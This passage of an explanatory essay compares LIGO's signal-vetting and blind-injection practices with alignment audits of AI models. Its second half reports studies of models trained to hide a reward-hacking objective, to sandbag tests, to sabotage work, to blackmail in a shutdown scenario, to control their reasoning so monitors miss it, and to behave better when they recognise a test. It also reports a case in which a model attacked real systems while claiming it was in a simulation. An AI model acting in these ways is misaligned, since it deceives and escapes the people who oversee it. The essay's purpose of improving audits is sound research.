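|---|---|
| *1-OGC* (2018) | 0.3% |
| IAS group (2019) | 71% |
| *2-OGC* (2019) | 18% |
| Ashton and Thrane (2020) | 3% |

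Ashton and Thrane (2020), in *The astrophysical odds of GW151216*, compared how well the data fitted a single merger recorded by both detectors with how well the data fitted noise, including unrelated glitches at the two sites. They did this instead of using time slides to estimate the background. They started from an estimate that a merger occurs somewhere in the universe in about one in 1,400 stretches of 0.2 seconds, nearly always too far away to detect.

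Their result depended mainly on how well they thought they knew the noise level. If they treated it as exactly known, the data favoured a signal over ordinary noise by a factor of about 330,000. Allowing for uncertainty in the noise level reduced this to about 40. Before considering glitches, the odds in favour of a signal were therefore

$$330{,}000\times7.4\times10^{-4}\approx240\qquad\text{or}\qquad40\times7.4\times10^{-4}\approx0.03$$

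If the first figure is right, GW151216 is almost certainly real. The second figure puts the probability that it is real at about 3%, and including glitches hardly changed that result.

Ashton and Thrane had a good reason to include the uncertainty. Without it, their method reported signals in time-shifted data, where there could be none. With it, the method still gave GW151012, the weak candidate that the collaborations had upgraded in 2018, a 99.7% chance of being real. But they measured the noise from only 31 four-second stretches just before the candidate, whereas the IAS group used 4,096 seconds of data and corrected for drift. A longer measurement might have left less uncertainty and given GW151216 a higher chance of being real. I think it is probably noise, but 3% may be too low.

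The estimate of the black holes' spins was also sensitive to assumptions. The main quantity is the effective spin,

$$\chi_{\rm eff}=\frac{m_1\chi_1+m_2\chi_2}{m_1+m_2}$$

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and χ₁ and χ₂ are the parts of the spins that point along the axis of the orbit. It is close to 1 if both black holes spin almost as fast as possible in the same direction as they orbit.

The IAS group estimated the effective spin under two priors, which are assumptions made before looking at the data about which values are likely. Under the first, all effective spins were equally likely, and the estimate was 0.81. Under the second, each black hole's spin could point in any direction, and the estimate was 0.60. High values are very rare under the second prior because both spins have to be fast and happen to line up. The chance that both black holes have an aligned spin above 0.8 is only about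 one in 10,000 under that prior, while the chance of an effective spin above 0.8 is about one in ten under the first.

The data fitted the first prior about 22 times better, but the choice of prior also affected what the source appeared to be. A very high aligned spin suggests that the black holes formed from two stars that already orbited each other, while a lower one is easier to explain if the black holes met in a dense star cluster. Several theorists published papers on what GW151216 implied before anyone had established that it was real.

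*Improving significance of binary black hole mergers in Advanced LIGO data* (2020) later claimed to confirm the candidate with deep learning. It offered the estimated masses and spins as further evidence of a merger, but this evidence is weak because Ashton and Thrane routinely fitted merger waveforms to glitches and got masses and spins for those too.

### Machine-learning searches

A machine-learning search uses a neural network, trained on examples of signals and noise, to score new data. The training signals are usually simulated, so the search still depends on predicted waveforms, but it doesn't have to compare the data with each one.

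*New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) describes AresGW's search of O3 and claims the first new events that a machine-learning search had found in more than one detector. Eight of AresGW's candidates are in none of the official, IAS or Open Gravitational-wave catalogues, according to the 2025 paper that counted the IAS candidates.

That paper presents another neural network, Aframe, which found 41 significant candidates in O3. Of these, 35 were among the IAS group's 65, so only about half of the 71 different candidates were found by both searches. Aframe gave one IAS candidate, GW200109_195634, a probability of being real (p_astro) of 0.44, just below the usual threshold. The IAS group had given it a much higher p_astro, even though the two searches had similar estimates of how often noise would produce such a candidate (the false-alarm rate).

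*Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (2025) reports a further search of O3. The search missed at least nine IAS candidates from the first half of the run that it had classed as detectable. By the IAS group's own probabilities, only two or three of the nine should be noise. The deep-learning search may be less sensitive to weak signals, so missing the candidates doesn't show that they are false. Aframe did find one of the nine, GW190707_083226.

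Neural networks can also rescore candidates found by an ordinary search. *Machine Learning to assess astrophysical origin of gravitational waves triggers* (2025) rescored candidates from MBTA, another official pipeline, and found one new candidate in O3. The method gave it a 92% chance of being real, although its false-alarm rate was about 20 a year. For the known event GW191113_071753, MBTA's original probability was 68%, while two versions of the new method gave 6% and 100%. The method's results depend too much on its settings to establish whether a doubtful candidate is real.

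### What the collaborations have taken up

After the IAS group published its pipeline, which corrected for drifting noise, Thomas Dent told the group that others had already noticed variations of that size, but that the searches for the official catalogue had not corrected for them. Within months, Dent and Nitz accounted for the drift in the ranking for *2-OGC*, which used the same PyCBC software as the collaborations.

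Outsiders and the collaborations reached the same view of GW151012 at about the same time. In 2018, *1-OGC* gave it a 97.6% chance of being real, and it entered the official catalogue the same year.

The archive has also begun to list outside results, under the name Community Catalogs. The list published in May 2026 includes the IAS group's search of the first half of O3. Listing the candidates makes them easier to find and compare, but the list is separate from the official catalogue, and inclusion doesn't mean that the collaborations accept them.

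### What public data cannot show

Outsiders can test every choice the collaborations make after calibration, including the waveforms, the treatment of glitches and the statistics. Those choices matter little for strong signals. Ashton and Thrane used a very different method from the official one and still put the chance that GW150914 was noise at about one in 11 million. Outsiders can also use the data to challenge a detection, as the Copenhagen group did.

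But any error in the strain that the collaborations release carries over into outside searches. From September to November 2024, the software that removes interference from the mains supply did not work properly at either LIGO site. For part of that time, the model of Hanford's response also did not include changes made to the detector. The collaborations corrected the strain before releasing it.

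Outsiders also can't repeat most of LIGO's checks on GW150914 itself, because the archive's regular releases of auxiliary channels begin only with O3.

A planted signal would also appear in the public strain, and a good outside search would find it. When the IAS group searched O1, it could remove the hardware injections from its list of candidates because LIGO had recorded their times.

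## What would planted-signal tests look like for AI motivations?

LIGO's injectors moved mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. Similarly, AI researchers train a hidden motive into a language model and ask colleagues who don't know what it is to find it. This is a practice version of an alignment audit, a systematic investigation of whether a model has objectives that its developers did not want. A model's motivations are the objectives that explain its behaviour across situations, including any it does not disclose. To practise finding them, auditors need models whose objectives somebody already knows.

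### The first auditing game

Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's answers. The reward model learns to imitate human judgments, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted this flaw in a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on invented documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model exploited the other five as well. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly rewarded them, so the researchers concluded that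 the model had learned a general objective of scoring well rather than 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit to this objective.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. After a period of free exploration, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search the model's training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could not, failed. On the fastest team, one researcher took 90 minutes to find the documents that described the mistakes.

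The teams catalogued the model's odd answers and asked it to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy). They also wrote the first words of an answer for it, and it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to interpret. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, and one of the patterns that became active led them to the documents.

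The researchers later found that an ordinary search of the training data, with the same sentence as the query, worked as well as this method, which had first looked like a way to extract knowledge the model was hiding. The autoencoder did better on a harder problem. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe turned up only recipes, but the autoencoder showed patterns related to reward-model mistakes while the model was writing one. By switching these patterns on and off, the researchers confirmed that the patterns caused the model to add chocolate.

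All three successes depended on a small set of documents that spelled out the flaw, and Anthropic warns that a real model may not have one. The auditors also knew that something was wrong, and they had only one model to examine, so the game couldn't show how often they would raise a false alarm. LIGO's analysts had a harder task in this respect, because the injectors might have planted nothing. (Anthropic compares its game to the capture-the-flag contests in which computer-security experts practise. The comparisons with LIGO here and below do not come from the AI researchers.)

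### One objective, two models

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. "Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour. Their version also exploited five mistakes that they had left out of its training. After they trained it not to confess, it almost never revealed its objective, even to an automated questioner that had been given the objective.

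Two tricks that had worked on the original model failed on the replica. Making the original write the user's next message had revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of attempts, and making it complete a text about "the assistant" had done so in 11.4%. A sparse autoencoder found a pattern that was active when the replica exploited the mistakes, but the pattern was also active on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether the pattern would have led a team to the answer.

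The two models had the same planted objective, but the same questions exposed it in only one of them. An audit's success therefore depends partly on how the model was built.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied how they built the test models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using sample conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Every combination produced a model, for a total of 14 × 2 × 2 = 56.

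The auditor was also an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool had 896 trials. Human teams could not repeat runs like this, because someone who has learned the answer can't take the test again.

| What the auditor could use | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to complete, written by a second AI | 58.0% |
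| Chat, plus user messages that the model writes itself, from prompts by a second AI | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus first words of an answer, written by a second AI | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked well mainly because the second AI wrote many varied prompts. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. Some tools made the auditor perform worse. A model pushed towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

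How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the auditor's tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. For the hardest type, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over plain chat.

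A bad result for one tool doesn't mean the whole approach fails. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a redesigned honesty tool that found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, while an auditor without it found 42% to 44%. But this test used only models that had learned from documents, which are easier to audit.

An auditor can succeed on AuditBench by naming a behaviour without explaining the motive behind it. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and an auditor can get nine of ten guesses wrong without penalty, so the success rates don't measure how often auditors raise false alarms.

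### Audits that included clean models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game run at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to study sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One group trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three clean models, and could give harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five models to provoke false alarms.

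A second group had 160 person-hours to tell the models apart. To win, it had to rate each sandbagging model at least 90% likely to be sandbagging and each clean one at most 50% likely, with evidence that a referee found clear enough. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed one of the two sandbagging models and flagged all three clean ones. With 80 more person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right.

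Anthropic had better results when it tested its own audit procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about the company's internal work. They trained three variants to sabotage that work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two clean models. Samuel Bowman, who also does this job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge all five with the help of an automated auditor. He identified them all correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. Coin flips would get all five right one time in 32.

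The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many showing minor misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Of these tests, this one is the closest to a real pre-release audit, because it used a lighter version of the same procedure on variants of a commercial model. It was also an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing or to notice when they were being tested. Together, the two games suggest that auditors can catch open sabotage but do much worse when somebody is trying to fool them.

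### A programme modelled on blind injection

These games were one-off exercises, and the auditors knew they were playing. A programme closer to LIGO's would mix planted models with the real ones that auditors examine before release:

1. A small group outside the audit team prepares the models. It seals a record of what it planted, how it did so and how often the behaviour appears.
2. The group decides at random how many models to plant, and the number can be zero.
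3. It adds clean models that have had just as much extra training, but on harmless material.
4. It uses several planting methods, including at least one that the people who built the auditing tools have never seen.
5. The auditors give a probability and their evidence for every model before anyone opens the record.
6. The group counts misses and false alarms separately.

The sealed record can expose mistakes by the planters as well as by the auditors, as it did with the sign error in LIGO's Big Dog exercise. The planters also need to check that the planted behaviour is present. Taylor and colleagues required each sandbagging model to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test with the password than without it, which showed that the model had the ability it was hiding.

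Clean models need extra training because auditors might otherwise learn to detect the training itself. The clean models in Anthropic's test misbehaved more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that customers use. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the clean models had behaved as well as that version, anyone could have identified the saboteurs from their average scores.

Such a programme would help real audits because auditors have no known answer to check their results against. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, with the model working as a simulated AI research assistant. If a test like that finds nothing, either the model is safe or the test is weak, and including a planted model in the same batch would help auditors tell which.

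Planted-signal tests have drawbacks, and LIGO ran into most of them. A planted model takes up time that auditors could spend on a real one. Auditors might also dismiss a real flaw as a plant, so they should have to treat every finding as real until the record of plants is opened. Someone who knows which models were sabotaged must be able to stop one from being released by mistake.

A few secret trials can't measure error rates well. AuditBench could supply more trials if it included models with no planted behavior, much as fake events supply larger numbers in dark-matter searches.

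### How many clean models are enough?

Suppose an audit flags clean models at an unknown rate f. If the models are independent, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result is

$$f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation works well when n is large. With 60 clean models and no false alarms, an auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 5%. Getting below 1% takes 300.

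For the two clean models in Anthropic's test, the exact formula gives a limit of 78%. By the same reasoning, catching all three saboteurs shows only that the audit misses fewer than 63% of such models, so a poor audit could still have classified all five models correctly.

Checking 300 clean models would take 120 hours at Bowman's pace, not counting the automated tests, and 9,600 person-hours at the pace of Taylor and colleagues' first round. Making 300 variants of one model would be easier than finding 300 different models, but the variants would share many quirks, so they would not be independent. LIGO's time slides have a similar problem because they reuse the same glitches.

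Even good error rates don't give the probability that a flagged model has a hidden motive. Suppose an audit catches 90% of such models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a hidden motive, the probability that a flagged model is one of them is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05}\approx15\%$$

Nobody knows how common hidden motives are, so an audit of a real model can't yet produce a figure like p_astro, the probability LIGO assigns to a candidate signal being real.

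### Would a real motive look like a planted one?

These calculations apply only to models like those in the test. Physicists can use general relativity to explain why a push from a laser is a fair substitute for a wave, but no theory predicts how a motive that arises in ordinary training would appear in a model's behaviour or internal activity. Such a motive could be spread through everything the model has learned, and it might not come from a small set of training documents or make the model sharply different from an earlier version. An auditing tool could get better at finding planted motives without getting better at finding real ones, and its test scores would not show this.

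There is evidence that tools do pick up traces of planting. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with planted behaviours or knowledge. They gave each model and its original version 10,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few words:

$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\rm trained}-h_i^{\rm original}\right)$$

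Here h is a list of numbers that describes the activity in a middle layer of the model, and N is the number of passages. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". It should have contained little information about baking if training had changed the model only where the planted behaviour was relevant. When the researchers added the average difference back into the model's activity, the model wrote about baking in reply to unrelated requests. An AI auditor with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the model.

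LIGO's analysts could agree not to look at the channels that recorded injections, but auditors can't ignore the trace left by planting a motivation, because it is part of the model they have to examine.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Model Organism Lottery* that this may not be enough. They planted three harmless behaviours in small models using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each behaviour appeared about equally often under every method. They then tried to detect the behaviours with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Mixing in unrelated data made the behaviour harder for the oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four.

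Other changes affected detection more. On average, the oracles identified the behaviour 41% of the time. That fell to 11% when the researchers built the behaviour into one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise, and to 16% when a second model learned it by imitating the first one's answers. The team suggests that a model trained by imitation avoids the unnatural style of the material used for planting. The models had about a billion parameters, far fewer than commercial ones, so the percentages may not hold for larger models. But the results show that equally strong behaviours can differ greatly in how easy they are to find.

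Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that researchers should check whether a model with a planted behaviour has kept its general abilities and still writes naturally, as well as whether it shows the behaviour. Some published models fail these checks. One group of models had learned to answer only yes or no and could no longer explain a decision. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, those with better general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a simple tool that translates internal activity into words (correlation 0.76).

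The authors reduce the damage by blending the planted model with the original:

$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\rm original}+q\,W_{\rm planted}$$

where W stands for the numbers that define a model and q runs from 0 to 1. A smaller q keeps the model closer to normal but weakens the planted behaviour.

Unrealistic planting can therefore bias a test in either direction. An audit that misses a planted motive might still catch real ones, because Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the failure may come from a badly made model.

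### Two replies to the objection

One reply is to keep some planting methods secret from the people who build the tools. A tool that works on models made in ways its designers never saw is less likely to depend on the traces of one method. AuditBench partly tested this, because its team tuned the tools only on models with the weaker training against confession. The best tool still found 83% of behaviours in document-trained models with the stronger training, but it lost almost all of its advantage on models trained on conversations. Success across many methods would be real evidence, though it would cover only methods that somebody had thought of.

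The other reply is to test tools on flaws that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried this with a method based on how easily a model learns. They train it on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but allow only a small fraction p of its adjustable numbers to change. They then compare the result with unrestricted training:

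$$R=\frac{\text{score after training a fraction }p}{\text{score after training everything}}$$

If the model already has the tendency, a small change should bring it out, and R should be high. The method worked on five planted models that were indistinguishable from clean ones when tested with ten kinds of trick question.

They then tried it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Another team had discovered this through a large search for unusual prompts, which found no sign that the model would lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

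This is better evidence than another success on planted models, but still limited. Earlier training may have made the model especially resistant to recommending drugs, which would also produce a low R. The auditor has to guess the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Any collection of natural flaws is also skewed towards those that current methods can detect, because somebody has already found each of them.

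Flaws that audits missed but that were found another way are more useful here. In a 2026 assessment of four security incidents, Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into real computer systems during exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while maintaining, against strong evidence, that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found the incidents by searching records of past tests. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, and the company could not trace the model's biased reasoning to a single cause in training.

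A blind programme could give auditors who don't know about the incident Mythos 5 and newer models that have less of the same flaw. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the incidents are now public, so most qualified auditors would know about them. The auditors would also have to use the earlier version of Anthropic's audit, because Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour. The earlier version had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real.

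## What would independent instruments for AI motivations look like?

Without a known answer to check against, auditors of a real model could compare several kinds of evidence, much as physicists compared Hanford with Livingston. There are five main candidates:

- Behaviour in tests: what the model does in situations that auditors have invented.
- Written reasoning: the working that many models write out before they answer, also called the chain of thought.
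- Internal activations: the numbers inside the model while it runs.
- Training records: the data, the rewards and the saved versions from different stages of training.
- Conduct in real use: what the model does for actual users.

### What each instrument has found

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that UK AISI ran on Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by mistake. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Because a small change in wording altered the rate by a factor of 30, we can't infer much from either figure about what Astra would do elsewhere.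 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, makes the same point about test results in general in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Written reasoning can show why a model did something, and developers use other AI models to monitor it. But OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter and more often nearly empty. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly.

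In tests, Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent text, so a task that needs long reasoning should still leave a trace. However, Astra can do more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. It is a "looped" model, which repeats some of its internal processing before it writes. Fortune (2026) reports that outside experts feared other companies would extend this technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the looped design did not cause Astra's greater control.

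Reading activations doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates internal activity into words that the model is inclined to write. For each layer ℓ, it computes

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{{\rm final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

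where h_{ℓ,t} is the activity in that layer at position t in the text, and h_{final,t'} is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change now would affect what the model is about to write. Averaging over 1,000 texts separates the model's general tendencies from the effects of one particular text. To read a new piece of activity, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every word in its vocabulary.

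Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model had written anything, the high-scoring words included "leverage" and "threatening". The lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and they warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might not show up in it.

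In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, only the teams that could search the training data found the planted objective. Saved versions of Astra show that its control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good results. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalise the reasoning itself, and is still looking for the cause.

To study conduct in real use, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its internal records and had both models redo the last step. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference of 39 is nearly four times the typical chance variation of about 10 (√107). But another AI model simulated the tools' responses, so this was partly a test. Records of what a model actually did would be stronger evidence, especially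 if they came from computers outside OpenAI, but auditors would still have to infer the motive from the conduct.

### What the instruments share

OpenAI trained Astra, designed most of these tests and built the monitors. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in the written-reasoning tests and also judged whether the replayed coding tasks looked real. If OpenAI's models share a blind spot, several of these instruments may have it too.

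Using another company's model as the judge would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

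Some of this agreement may not come from shared training. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key has a mistake, two models that give the right answer will be counted as agreeing on a wrong one. Whatever the cause, a judge that shares an error will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from their own company.

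The study measured knowledge, so it doesn't show how often two monitors would miss the same sabotage. Even a modest correlation between their misses would matter, as it does for gravitational-wave detectors. If each monitor misses 5% of cases and the correlation is 0.3, both miss about 1.7% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent.

### When a model recognises a test

Lightning can disturb detectors on different continents at once. Similarly, a model that recognises a test could mislead most of these instruments at once. It behaves well, its written reasoning contains nothing incriminating, and its activations may show no harmful plan because it hasn't formed one. The results then all suggest that the model is harmless, but together they are no stronger evidence than one of them alone.

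Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one scenario, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But references to being in a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

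Gurnee and colleagues examined whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's activations contained signs of words such as "fake" and "fictional". The team removed these and similar signals and ran the scenario again. The share of runs in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This agrees with earlier findings, including joint work by Apollo and OpenAI in 2025, that models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. Sonnet 4.5 still refused on ethical grounds in most of the altered runs. Some of the removed signals stood for general words such as "experiment" and "scenario", so the removal may have changed more than test recognition.

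More realistic tests only partly solve this. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes a simulator that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company. Three Claude models couldn't reliably distinguish its simulations from real use when the tasks were based on the work of AISI's own staff. The models could still recognise alignment tests if asked, because the tasks themselves were unusual.

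The opposite mistake is also dangerous, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while maintaining that it was in a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real can still do harm if it is wrong.

### Checks from outside the company

Outside evaluators can look for problems that a developer has missed or would prefer not to find. UK AISI found no sabotage of safety research by the three Claude models it tested, although two of them often refused to help with some of that research. The simulator it used is built on Petri, Anthropic's testing program, so the check was not fully independent of the developer.

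In August 2025 the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for harmful help. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Claude models declined up to 70% of questions they were unsure about, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.

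Like Weber's rivals, neither company had a reason to protect the other's claims. But each tested only finished models and could not examine how the other had trained them.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill that gap. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outsiders work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced Accenture as the first evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. This arrangement seems to conflict with a letter that more than 100 researchers signed the same day, asking that evaluators have no other significant business with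 the companies they assess (AFP, *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*).

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, says it takes no money from AI companies, although critics point to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced an arrangement on October 15 that gives six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team and doesn't let Anthropic veto publication of their analysis.

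OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On November 16 it signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post that quotes the terms, says six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential information, but it can't redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run.

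According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

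These evaluators will still see training records and unreleased models, which outsiders rarely see. In an earlier pilot inside OpenAI, researchers from METR and Redwood found several flaws in its monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified this.

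Giving outsiders access doesn't guarantee an independent check, because they may depend on the same AI judges. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

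### Measuring chance agreement

If two instruments flag the same episode, auditors need to know how often that would happen by accident. Physicists answer this question with time slides, and auditors could do something similar. (This idea and the one in the next section are untested proposals, and do not come from the AI researchers cited here.)

Suppose a monitor that reads a model's actions flags 100 of 50,000 episodes, and a tool that reads activations flags 250. Auditors could pair the monitor's result for each episode with the other tool's result for an unrelated episode, count the pairs in which both flagged, and repeat this with many different pairings. The average count would be 100 × 250/50,000, or 0.5. If the two tools actually flag five of the same episodes, chance would produce that much overlap only about once in 6,000 tries.

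But both tools might simply react to the same subject. Suppose 5,000 of the episodes are about cybersecurity, and these account for 80 of the monitor's flags and 200 of the other tool's. Auditors should then shuffle episodes only within the same subject, much as LIGO compares a candidate only with noise from its own class. The expected number of accidental double flags is

$$\sum_c\frac{a_c\,b_c}{N_c}=\frac{80\times200}{5{,}000}+\frac{20\times50}{45{,}000}\approx3.2$$

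where N_c is the number of episodes on subject c, and a_c and b_c are the numbers that each tool flagged. Chance would now produce five or more double flags about 22% of the time, so the result that looked like strong evidence is unremarkable.

Like time slides, shuffling can't measure disturbances that affect both tools in the same episode. It also can't reveal a motive that neither tool detects.

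### Auxiliary channels for an AI model

LIGO uses auxiliary channels to look for disturbances that could affect several detectors at once, and auditors could record similar readings. The most useful would be whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, measured from its activations as well as its written reasoning. Auditors could also record how much reasoning the model wrote and whether the simulated tools gave contradictory outputs.

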